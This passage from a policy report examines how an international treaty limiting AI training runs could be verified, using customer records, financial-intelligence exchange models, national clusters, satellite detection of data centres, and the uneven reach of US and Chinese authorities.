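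The other body, the Egmont Group, is a network of 186 financial intelligence units, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*. Its members must follow its *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025). A unit that wants information should describe its case, explain the link to the other country and ask only for what it needs. The other unit should try to give at least a partial answer within 30 business days. It may refuse if the first unit can't protect the information or doesn't cooperate in return. The first unit needs permission to use the answer for anything other than the agreed purpose.

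The table shows how the same steps could work for compute.

| Step | Banking | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | The bank checks who owns the importer | The provider checks who owns customer C-209 |
| Report | The bank reports suspicious payments to the national unit | The provider reports every rental above a threshold to a national authority |
| Analyse | The unit compares reports from different banks | The authority adds up each owner's rentals from different providers |
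| Ask abroad | The unit sends its foreign counterpart a specific request | The authority asks whether the same owner rents chips in the other country |
| Answer | The counterpart gets the information from its own banks | The counterpart gets the information from its own providers |
| Use | The first unit needs consent for any new use | The first authority needs consent before it tells, say, export control officials |

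The last step is meant to keep Washington from using Chinese customers' names to enforce its chip restrictions. But China might never find out if Washington broke the rule, and China's main remedy would be to stop answering requests.

Timing would also be a problem. Thirty business days is about six weeks, so an authority that asked on day 44 of the 87-day example run might not get an answer until day 86.

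A more basic difficulty is that an authority must suspect a developer before it can request information. When a developer divides a run among four providers in two countries, as in the earlier example, each national authority sees only legal use and has no grounds for a request. Sharing information without waiting for a request could solve this. If each authority told the other about every owner whose use exceeds a tenth of the limit, both would report this developer.

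States might not have to exchange full lists. *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) describes FCInet, a system in which tax and financial crime investigators send one another filters built from the names of people in their cases. A recipient can check its own suspects against the filter without receiving the other country's list of names. Compute authorities could use the same method to find owners who appear in both countries' records, provided both had identified the owner correctly. A recipient might still misuse the filter by testing names it had no good reason to check.

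### Sending records automatically

Tax authorities exchange bank account data routinely, without needing grounds for suspicion. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the Common Reporting Standard for this purpose in 2014. Banks identify where their customers are resident for tax purposes and report foreign residents' balances and investment income to the local tax authority, which sends the data to each customer's country of residence once a year. More than 100 jurisdictions take part.

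Automatic exchange produces far more data than individual requests. Financial intelligence units made 22,538 exchanges in 2017, or fewer than 140 per unit, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange*. Tax authorities automatically exchange information on more than 100 million accounts a year. This also seems to work fairly well. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in ten years, largely because of automatic exchange.

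For compute, the most useful feature is that one authority receives all the reports about a customer. If the developer in the example were Chinese and two of its providers were in Malaysia, Malaysia would report those two rentals to China. The Chinese authority could then add up all four rentals.

Unfortunately, this sends the evidence to the developer's own government, while verifying a treaty requires other governments to see it. China would learn more about its own developer, but the United States would learn nothing. The exchange would also miss a developer that rented chips only in its home country, because the standard covers foreign customers. A compute treaty would have to include domestic customers and send a copy of each report to an international secretariat. Governments have not accepted either requirement for tax.

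The timetable would have to change too. Tax authorities normally exchange each year's data by the end of September the following year. If states reported training runs on that schedule, the report on a run that ended on 26 May could arrive 16 months later.

China has exchanged data under the tax standard since 2018. The United States has never joined and shows no sign of doing so. Under its own law, FATCA, foreign banks report their American customers to it, but it generally sends less information back. Elisa Casi and colleagues found in 2020 that the standard had reduced foreign deposits in tax havens, but that some of the money had apparently moved to the United States. A country with many chips for rent could attract customers in the same way if it stayed outside a compute agreement.

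### Someone to check the requests

The United States and the EU have an unusual agreement on using international payment data to track the financing of terrorism. Swift, a company based in Belgium, carries messages between banks about these payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained large amounts of this data from Swift. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006, and the two sides agreed on rules in 2010, after the European Parliament had rejected an earlier version.

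The Treasury still sends its request to Swift, but also sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks whether the request explains why the data are necessary and is as narrow as possible. If Europol approves, Swift has to send the data. American analysts may search the data for a person only if they already have reason to link that person to terrorism. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the EU, can watch the searches and block them.

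A compute agreement could adopt both checks. A US inspector who wanted the records of all Chinese rentals above 1,000 H100s in March would have to convince a referee that she needed them to verify the training limit. A Chinese overseer could then watch her searches, though this would protect the data only if the inspector had no other copy.

The referee also has to understand what it is approving. In 2011 Europol's supervisory body found that the Treasury's written requests were too general for Europol to check properly, and that Europol had approved them all anyway. American officials had given some of the explanation orally. A government that based a request for compute records on secret intelligence would also be tempted to write as little as possible.

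The European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension in 2013, after leaks about American surveillance, but the European Commission kept it, and there is no sign that either side has ended it since. The agreement has lasted between allies, and the Treasury doesn't depend on a suspect's government for the data because Swift holds them. The United States and China would need a separate negotiation to choose a referee.

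### Grading the system instead of the violation

FATF sends experts from other governments to judge whether a country's anti-money-laundering system works, in what it calls a mutual evaluation. It doesn't investigate individual cases. According to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026), the evaluators first check whether a country has the laws and institutions that FATF recommends. Then they rate how well the system achieves 11 goals in practice, as high, substantial, moderate or low. In its latest evaluation, Canada received a substantial rating on six goals and a moderate rating on five.

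The newest evaluation of the United States came out on 1 December 2026. The country scored high or substantial on nine of the 11 goals and largely or fully met 30 of the 40 recommendations (ABC Color, *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos*, 2026). FATF still placed it under closer follow-up and gave it three years to correct the main problems, including how hard it is for outsiders to find out who really owns American companies. Congress passed a law on this in 2021, but the government later exempted companies formed in the United States. According to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026), a note on a personal website about offshore finance, the country was rated low on ownership transparency, the worst of the four possible ratings.

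FATF's 2019 evaluation of China also gave it a low rating for ownership transparency. China has since required companies to file information about their owners, and it might get a higher rating in a new evaluation. But national totals can't replace linking several rentals to one owner, and both countries have done badly at identifying owners even for bank customers, after decades of rules.

A compute treaty could use such evaluations to find weak record keeping before anyone exploited it. Foreign experts could test whether providers check who owns their customers and whether the national authority can combine the providers' reports. The experts wouldn't need every customer's records, so governments might accept these visits more readily than inspections of a suspected violation.

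However, evaluations are slow. FATF's experts visited the United States in March 2026 (FATF, 2026), and their findings appeared about nine months later, enough time for three example runs. The previous evaluation was ten years earlier.

The ratings also don't measure how much crime gets through. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money that passed through the financial system. Financial intelligence can still be worthwhile at that seizure rate, because it leads to prosecutions and makes crime more expensive. A training limit has much less room for failure, since a single forbidden run may produce the model the treaty was meant to prevent.

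Results are poorest where governments have little capacity. Evaluators gave a low rating to 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. That should matter less for compute, because those countries are likely to have few very large clusters.

### What Russia's suspension cost

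FATF suspended Russia on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and had never suspended a member before. Russia lost access to meetings and documents but still had to follow FATF's standards, according to Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war*. FATF (2026) confirmed after its June 2026 meeting that the suspension was still in force. It remained in force at the end of October, according to *FATF* by the Russian state broadcaster's Vesti.ru.

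Suspension from FATF is milder than being placed on one of its public lists, which puts strong pressure on a country because banks abroad then treat it as riskier. AML Intelligence (2025) reported that Ukraine wanted Russia on the blacklist, which could have restricted Russia's access to financial markets. FATF has not put Russia on either of its lists.

In October 2023, the Egmont Group suspended Russia's financial intelligence unit, Rosfinmonitoring. It said that "trust is the key foundation for any cooperation" and that Rosfinmonitoring's position on its government's actions had badly damaged that trust (Egmont Group, 2023). Five people who had dealt with the unit described it as an arm of Russia's security service, according to AML Intelligence. Znotina, in *Right decision to suspend Russia from Egmont*, said the unit's requests had been political and had targeted opponents. The unit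 called the suspension "all politics" and said it had no legal basis, TASS reported.

A national compute authority might have the same weakness. It could be independent by law while the security service told it which rentals to leave out or which foreign companies to ask about.

Suspension also stopped some of the exchange the group exists to provide. According to TASS, Russia's ambassador in Washington said Rosfinmonitoring would have to pause some international investigations and that the United States would suffer too. He had an interest in saying so, but his point is fair. If a compute agreement expelled a country for falsifying its records, the other parties would also lose any true records it had been sending.

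### Wagman's case for cooperating without trust

Shlomit Wagman once headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired FATF's group on risks. In September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, she argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) that the two countries could make a safety agreement without trusting each other. She reasoned that neither would gain from losing control of an AI system that can copy itself or help someone build a biological weapon, so they could agree to prevent a few catastrophes without agreeing about privacy, censorship or military AI.

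She would have the countries choose early warning signs and decide in advance which kinds of development to slow or pause when the signs appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent limit on the pace of development. One of her examples is an unusual rise in the use of computing power, which provider records could show without revealing what the chips were doing.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Cheating only has to be likely enough to come to light, and expensive enough, that a government would rather comply. In simplified form, the condition is

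chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from cheating.

If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the loss has to be more than four times the gain.

Wagman had explained why she looks to finance a few months earlier, in *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (2026). She pointed out that nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable sites, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial equipment all over the world. FATF spread responsibility across governments and banks, attached real consequences to failure, and didn't have to wait decades for countries to ratify a treaty. More than 120 countries adopted the framework she helped design for cryptocurrencies. For AI, she wants independent panels to assess both companies and states, and countries that comply to get better access to markets. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China would be essential, but that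 only a broader coalition, such as the G20, could keep up the pressure. Var Shankar made a similar proposal for the G7's work on AI in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*.

FATF is good evidence that states can cooperate without trusting each other much. The United States and China are both members (FATF, 2025) and evaluate each other's systems. An American official and then a Chinese official held the FATF presidency between 2018 and 2020.

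The Egmont Group bases the exchange of actual customer information on "mutual trust", a phrase that also appears in the charter it revised last November (Egmont Group, 2025). China's financial intelligence unit was not a member when FATF evaluated the country in 2019, and there is no clear sign that it has joined since. The American and Chinese units signed their own memorandum on sharing information in 2015, but how much they have shared is not public. So the two rivals clearly take part in the financial system's reviews of laws and institutions, but it is less clear that they exchange customer information. Inspectors of a training limit would need both kinds of cooperation.

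A broader coalition may be easier to form than to make effective. In September 2026, Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries called for international standards and verification methods for advanced AI, and urged governments to explore creating an institution. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

### When the government is the suspect

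Financial intelligence works best when the government wants to catch the offender. A Canadian official loses nothing if the furniture importer goes to prison. Banks also have a strong reason to report, because their regulator can penalize them heavily. TD Bank's penalties for failing to report a money-laundering network in time totaled about $3.1 billion, ABC Color reported, which is the kind of loss Wagman's condition requires.

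The same method would work against an AI company that hid a large training run from its own government. But if the government ordered or protected the run, nobody in the country would impose the penalty, and the national authority would have a strong reason to answer foreign requests falsely or late. A government that wanted a lead in AI might also gain a great deal from the run. Private companies develop most advanced AI today, as Wagman notes, but a treaty binds states, and a state that signed one might secretly start doing the training its companies had been doing in public.

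FATF puts pressure on governments mainly by listing them, and this has worked mainly on countries that wanted to get off the lists. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco completed their reforms and left the grey list in October 2026. Iran and North Korea remained on the blacklist, and FATF still called for countermeasures against both, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF has called for countermeasures against North Korea since 2011, but the government has not complied. FATF also decides by consensus, and it is hard to imagine its members all agreeing to blacklist the United States or China.

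Financial records can still expose a government when other countries hold some of them. In January 2016, Malaysia's attorney general cleared Prime Minister Najib Razak over money linked to the state investment fund 1MDB. Investigators in the United States, Switzerland and Singapore kept tracing the money through banks in their own countries. A Malaysian court convicted Najib in 2020, after he had lost power.

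Compute records could help in the same way when a developer rents chips abroad. If a Chinese developer used a cluster in Malaysia, or an American one used a cluster in Norway, the host country would have less reason than the developer's own government to protect the developer. If the host had joined the agreement, it could report the rental to a secretariat. If the developer trained on chips in its own country, a foreign authority would have to request the records from the government it suspected.

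## How much frontier training would leave no customer record?

Even an honest government has no customer record to hand over if nobody rented the compute used for training. A developer can train on chips that it or its parent company owns, and a government can use a national cluster. Either could also use a data centre that the state never declared. About half of the biggest American developers' compute is in-house.

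### Who rents and who owns

The best public figures come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips. It estimates how much compute five American developers had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names the developers' main suppliers.

| Developer | Million H100-equivalents (90% range) | Whose chips |
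|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Nearly all rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Nearly all rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly Meta's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Its parent company's |

OpenAI and Anthropic together have about 48 per cent of the total. Meta probably rented around 90,000 H100-equivalents at the time, but it may have rented none. It had signed deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius that would increase its rentals later.

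These figures cover everything the developers do with their chips, not just large training runs. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run finished models, and in 2024 most of its research compute went on experiments rather than final training runs. The share of large training runs without a customer record could therefore be well above or below half. But the developers with in-house chips have enough of them to reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in the treaty proposals. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, could do so in about 47 days if it used all its chips at 40 per cent of peak speed.

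The division between renters and owners is also shifting. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, while SpaceX has begun renting out chips to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX therefore has customer records for part of Anthropic's work but none for the work of its own in-house AI developer. Some chips pass through two providers, because Microsoft rents them from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. The smaller company's records would name Microsoft, so an inspector would need Microsoft's records to find the developer.

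Comparable figures for China don't seem to exist. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far. Chinese start-ups can rent from Alibaba and ByteDance, which have long run their own data centres and also develop leading models. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* reports that the start-up Moonshot was hiring someone to procure cloud computing, while its competitor MiniMax was seeking staff to help build its own data centres.

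DeepSeek is likely to use both its own data centers and rented ones. It plans a 1-gigawatt campus in Inner Mongolia and will also rent from other companies, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?* reports that DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in the region to run its models but still relies on Nvidia chips to train them. That could change, since other Chinese companies already train on domestic chips. Meituan said in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 of them, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*.

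A developer that both rents and owns chips could do its permitted training on the rented chips and a forbidden run on the chips it owns. Its customer records would then be accurate and contain nothing suspicious.

### When the developer is its own provider

A rental leaves records at two companies with opposite interests, since the customer will complain if the bill is too high and the provider will notice if it is too low. Outsiders can also check the payments against other evidence. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 as 1.74 million H100-equivalents based on the electrical capacity OpenAI had disclosed, and 1.64 million based on its reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were much further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

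Google DeepMind trains on Google's chips, so there is no such payment to check. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and that DeepMind used somewhere between a third and two-thirds of them. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, but that half includes other companies' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Advertising, search and other products also need AI chips. The 20,000 H100s in the example run would be about 0.6 per cent of Google's fleet, far too small a share to notice in company-wide totals.

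Google must still keep records, because its engineers need them to assign chips to jobs and to find out why a job failed. A treaty could require the company to turn these into entries like the one for customer C-209, with DeepMind as the customer, and to lodge a hash commitment every day. Google's cloud business may also object if it loses chips to DeepMind that it could have rented out. But both report to the same chief executive, who could order them to agree on a false figure.

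Outsiders do hold some useful records. Investors part-own some of SpaceXAI's data centres, and companies sometimes use their data centres as security for loans. Investors and lenders will want to know how many chips a data centre holds, though they have little reason to ask what the chips computed.

The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range in the table, even though the company trains on its own chips. This is probably because much of its compute is in a few large, well-known data centres, whereas Google and Meta share their chips among many uses. A treaty could therefore require companies to do their large training runs in separate halls with their own electricity meters. Inspectors would then have far fewer chips to account for and wouldn't need to examine a company's other operations, such as Google's advertising business.

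Even when a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider that keeps the records may not be independent of the developer. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. A provider that has built a campus for one customer has a lot to lose by reporting that customer.

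### Training on a national cluster

Companies own most of the world's AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. About 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales that year went to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support. The owners of those chips also seem to be mostly companies.

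Some governments nevertheless have clusters big enough for a large training run. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in the number formats common in training. On paper it could complete the example run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP in about 40 days at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The US government built it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and much of what it computes is secret, although the number of chips is public.

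In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced a much larger machine for Argonne National Laboratory, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which would equal about 250,000 H100s. The publicly funded supercomputer JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and the European Commission has been planning "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, in partnership with companies.

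The Chinese government is steering data centre construction through a national plan called East Data West Computing. The plan aimed to raise the country's capacity to 3 × 10^20 operations per second by 2025 (Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). This figure counts operations on 32-bit numbers, a more precise format than AI training usually needs, so it doesn't convert directly into a number of H100s. In 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres, many of which must be commercial.

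China has largely stopped entering its newest supercomputers in the international rankings. The United States put several of China's national supercomputing centres on a trade blacklist in 2015 and 2021, saying the centres supported nuclear weapons work or military modernisation. Beijing would expect any American inspector who asked for the centres' records to be looking for more than AI training.

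A treaty could require a national cluster to keep records as if it had customers, and civilian centres already do nearly the same. Researchers from any country can apply for time on the US Department of Energy's open supercomputers, and the department publishes the largest awards with the researchers' names and the hours they received. Software logs who ran each job, on which processors and for how long. The operator could give each project a code and report its chip-hours in the format cloud companies use.

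For open research, such records would be nearly as useful as commercial ones, because a university team in another country knows roughly how much computing time it used and could report a discrepancy if the operator had attributed a secret training run to its account.

Secret work has no such witnesses, so the record is just a more detailed declaration. A chip count or meter reading could still contradict it. But the United States is very unlikely to let a Chinese inspector install a power meter in a hall where scientists simulate nuclear weapons, and China would no doubt refuse an equivalent American request.

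Armed forces also rent chips. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts that include classified work. Customer records for that work exist, but the provider may not show them to anyone without a security clearance.

National clusters are probably the smallest of these gaps today, but they could become the largest. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will take part in major future AI projects.

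### Data centres that nobody declares

An inspector first has to discover that the chips at an undeclared site exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many could escape notice. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, a category that covers purchases by Chinese companies and doesn't mean government ownership. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

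Koopmanschap and Barten think that further research could trace many of these chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, though they count "chips" while Epoch AI's total of about 20 million is in H100-equivalents. A million H100s could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than any proposed limit allows. The bound also seems too low, because a chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. For example, a state could hide chips that belong to a well-known company.

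Far fewer chips have a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the large sites Epoch AI had identified held 15 per cent of the 20.2 million, but that percentage comes from an older total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered. Those sites would hold about 12 per cent of 20.2 million.

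Epoch AI has since found many more data centres. By 6 November 2026 its database covered about 45 per cent of the AI computing capacity in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, though the true share could be from 30 to 78 per cent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on big, recent sites. Researchers may also find a different share of secret sites. They usually look for a data centre in satellite images after learning of it from a company announcement, a news report or a building permit, and a state with a secret data centre would publish none of those.

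### What satellites miss

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre. The table also shows how long each site would need to reach three possible training limits when running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| H100s at the site | Cooling equipment outside | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
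|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

A site too small for satellites to recognise would need most of a year or longer to exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but a site with 1,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP every month. Several small sites could also share a training run.

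Electricity records have the same weakness, because small sites are hard to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world use more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough that investigators could examine them all. But a site with 100 chips uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of such customers.

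The 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single 2025 study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four used only 3.2 megawatts, so the software wasn't tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can't establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

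The threshold may also be too low for some large sites. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, but notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside and can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Amazon isn't trying to hide these buildings. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power. It also says it probably misses many sites below 100 megawatts.

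How much compute fits under the threshold depends on the chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1.1 million and uses 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. At those rates, a secret site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 megawatts with the Huawei chips but only 8.5 with the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. China would therefore find it easier to hide a cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips than a cluster of Chinese chips with the same computing capacity.

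Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state actively conceals its data centres, nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a data centre it has found, because cloud companies keep many of their deals with developers secret. The provider's customer records would identify the users once the state had admitted that the site existed.

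Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if states tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would only have to search for chips hidden before the agreement began. The hidden stock would stop growing, though it might already be big enough for training that exceeds the limit.

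## Would record-based verification bear equally on rival states?

A treaty could give every compute provider the same duties and still expose one country much more than another. The United States has most of the world's AI chips and most of the largest cloud companies. China has far fewer chips, and several of its leading developers rent additional chips abroad, often in places where American rules already apply to them.

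### Where the chips are and who runs them

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The estimate dates from October 2026, draws on customs records and includes Chinese-made chips. It shows where the chips went but doesn't establish who uses them, because many customers connect from elsewhere, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes.

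In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) ask how much AI compute is on a country's territory, and the nationality of the data centres' owners and of the chipmakers. They studied nine public cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the global market. These providers had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres, and 132 of the regions had AI chips, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports. The 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment suitable for training. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder.

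A region counts once in these figures whether it has 1,000 chips or 100,000. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses investment value as a rough measure of size. It covers 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. By value, American companies operated 48 per cent of these projects and Chinese companies 5 per cent, while 36 per cent had no identifiable operator. The Chinese share is probably too low, since there is little public information about projects in China.

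### Three kinds of reach

A government has the firmest hold over data centres on its own soil, whatever the operator's nationality.

A state can also give orders to its own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues explain that international law lets a state claim authority over its nationals, including companies, wherever they act. China makes its companies hand over data stored in other countries, as the United States does under its CLOUD Act.

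Through those companies, a government can reach foreign customers too, even if the customers have no office in the country.

Richardson and colleagues estimate how far the first two kinds of reach extend for Washington. They take a figure of 54 per cent for the share of the world's computing capacity on American soil and add the American-run part of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76.

The 54 per cent figure covers large data centres in general. The same calculation with Epoch AI's figure for AI chips, 72 per cent, gives about 85 per cent. Both results are upper estimates of what the United States could see, because the host state could block a legal claim or the company could refuse to cooperate. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would usually have to negotiate with the host state.

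### ByteDance in Malaysia

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Aolani Cloud would buy the chips from the server assembler Aivres for about $2.5 billion, according to W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). AInauten's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* describes Aolani as based in Singapore and operating only in Malaysia.

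If a B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, the cluster would equal 90,000 H100s. It could reach 10^26 FLOP in 32 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. The table shows which governments could ask for the records of such a run.

| Record | Who holds it | Which government could demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server deliveries | Nvidia, Aivres | The United States, through its export rules; Malaysia, at customs |
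| Contract, number of chips and hours | Aolani | Malaysia; Singapore, if Aolani is based there |
| Electricity use | Aolani and the grid company | Malaysia |
| Code, training data and purpose of the run | ByteDance | China |

When the Journal's report came out, the US government had no direct right to see Aolani's invoices. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* concluded that the deal broke no rules. The Commerce Department's proposed 2024 reporting rule wouldn't have given the government access either, because on its face it didn't apply to non-American providers, according to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024).

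Under the November 2026 rule, Aolani has until mid-February 2027 to get an American licence if it is already serving ByteDance on the scale of the planned cluster, which is more than 100 times the threshold. It couldn't avoid the requirement by spreading the chips over several connected sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, as The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), BIS also treats awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, so suppliers can't avoid the rule simply by not asking questions.

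The rule has a limited exemption for software that recommends products or videos, if the software contains no generative model and the companies report its use. ByteDance presumably needs many chips to recommend TikTok videos. BIS would need more than an invoice to determine whether the exemption applies to a given cluster.

Nvidia may end up knowing more than BIS. It has told partners that they must join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official status, and that 51 per cent of their services must go to non-Chinese clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. The chipmaker's nationality matters here because an American company could be tracking chips in a Malaysian building that no American company runs.

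If ByteDance rented from Microsoft in Malaysia instead, Washington could order Microsoft to produce the contract and the usage records. If it rented from Alibaba, Beijing could do the same, and Washington's only leverage would be its rules on the chips. Malaysia could ask either provider for the records, but it couldn't make ByteDance's engineers in China explain what they had trained.

### Who would have more to show?

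American providers' records could reveal a good deal about Chinese developers that rent from them, but almost nothing about what Alibaba trains in its own data centres in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute without a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme or something similar, but such a scheme would mainly cover rented compute. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Any records of how most of the rest is used would be in China.

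China can study American companies much more easily than the United States can study Chinese ones, because American companies disclose so much to their investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to work out how many chips individual American firms own, but it groups all Chinese buyers together and leaves out smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures on Chinese clusters as minimums and omits China from a chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

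If both countries made the same declarations, the United States would probably learn more that it didn't already know. But it would also have to account for about seven times as much compute, including nearly everything that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Each government could therefore believe, with some reason, that it was giving away more than it got.

An honest Chinese declaration would also have to include smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total. If China listed these chips by serial number, American prosecutors could trace the sellers. If China left them out, it could use them to exceed any of the proposed limits within 90 days. The United States might have to promise not to use the declared serial numbers in smuggling cases,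 which would be hard to get through Congress.

### What Beijing and Singapore have said

China's official complaints have been about export controls, but they would apply equally to customer records that Washington obtained by threatening to withhold chips. On 17 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the new US chip rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

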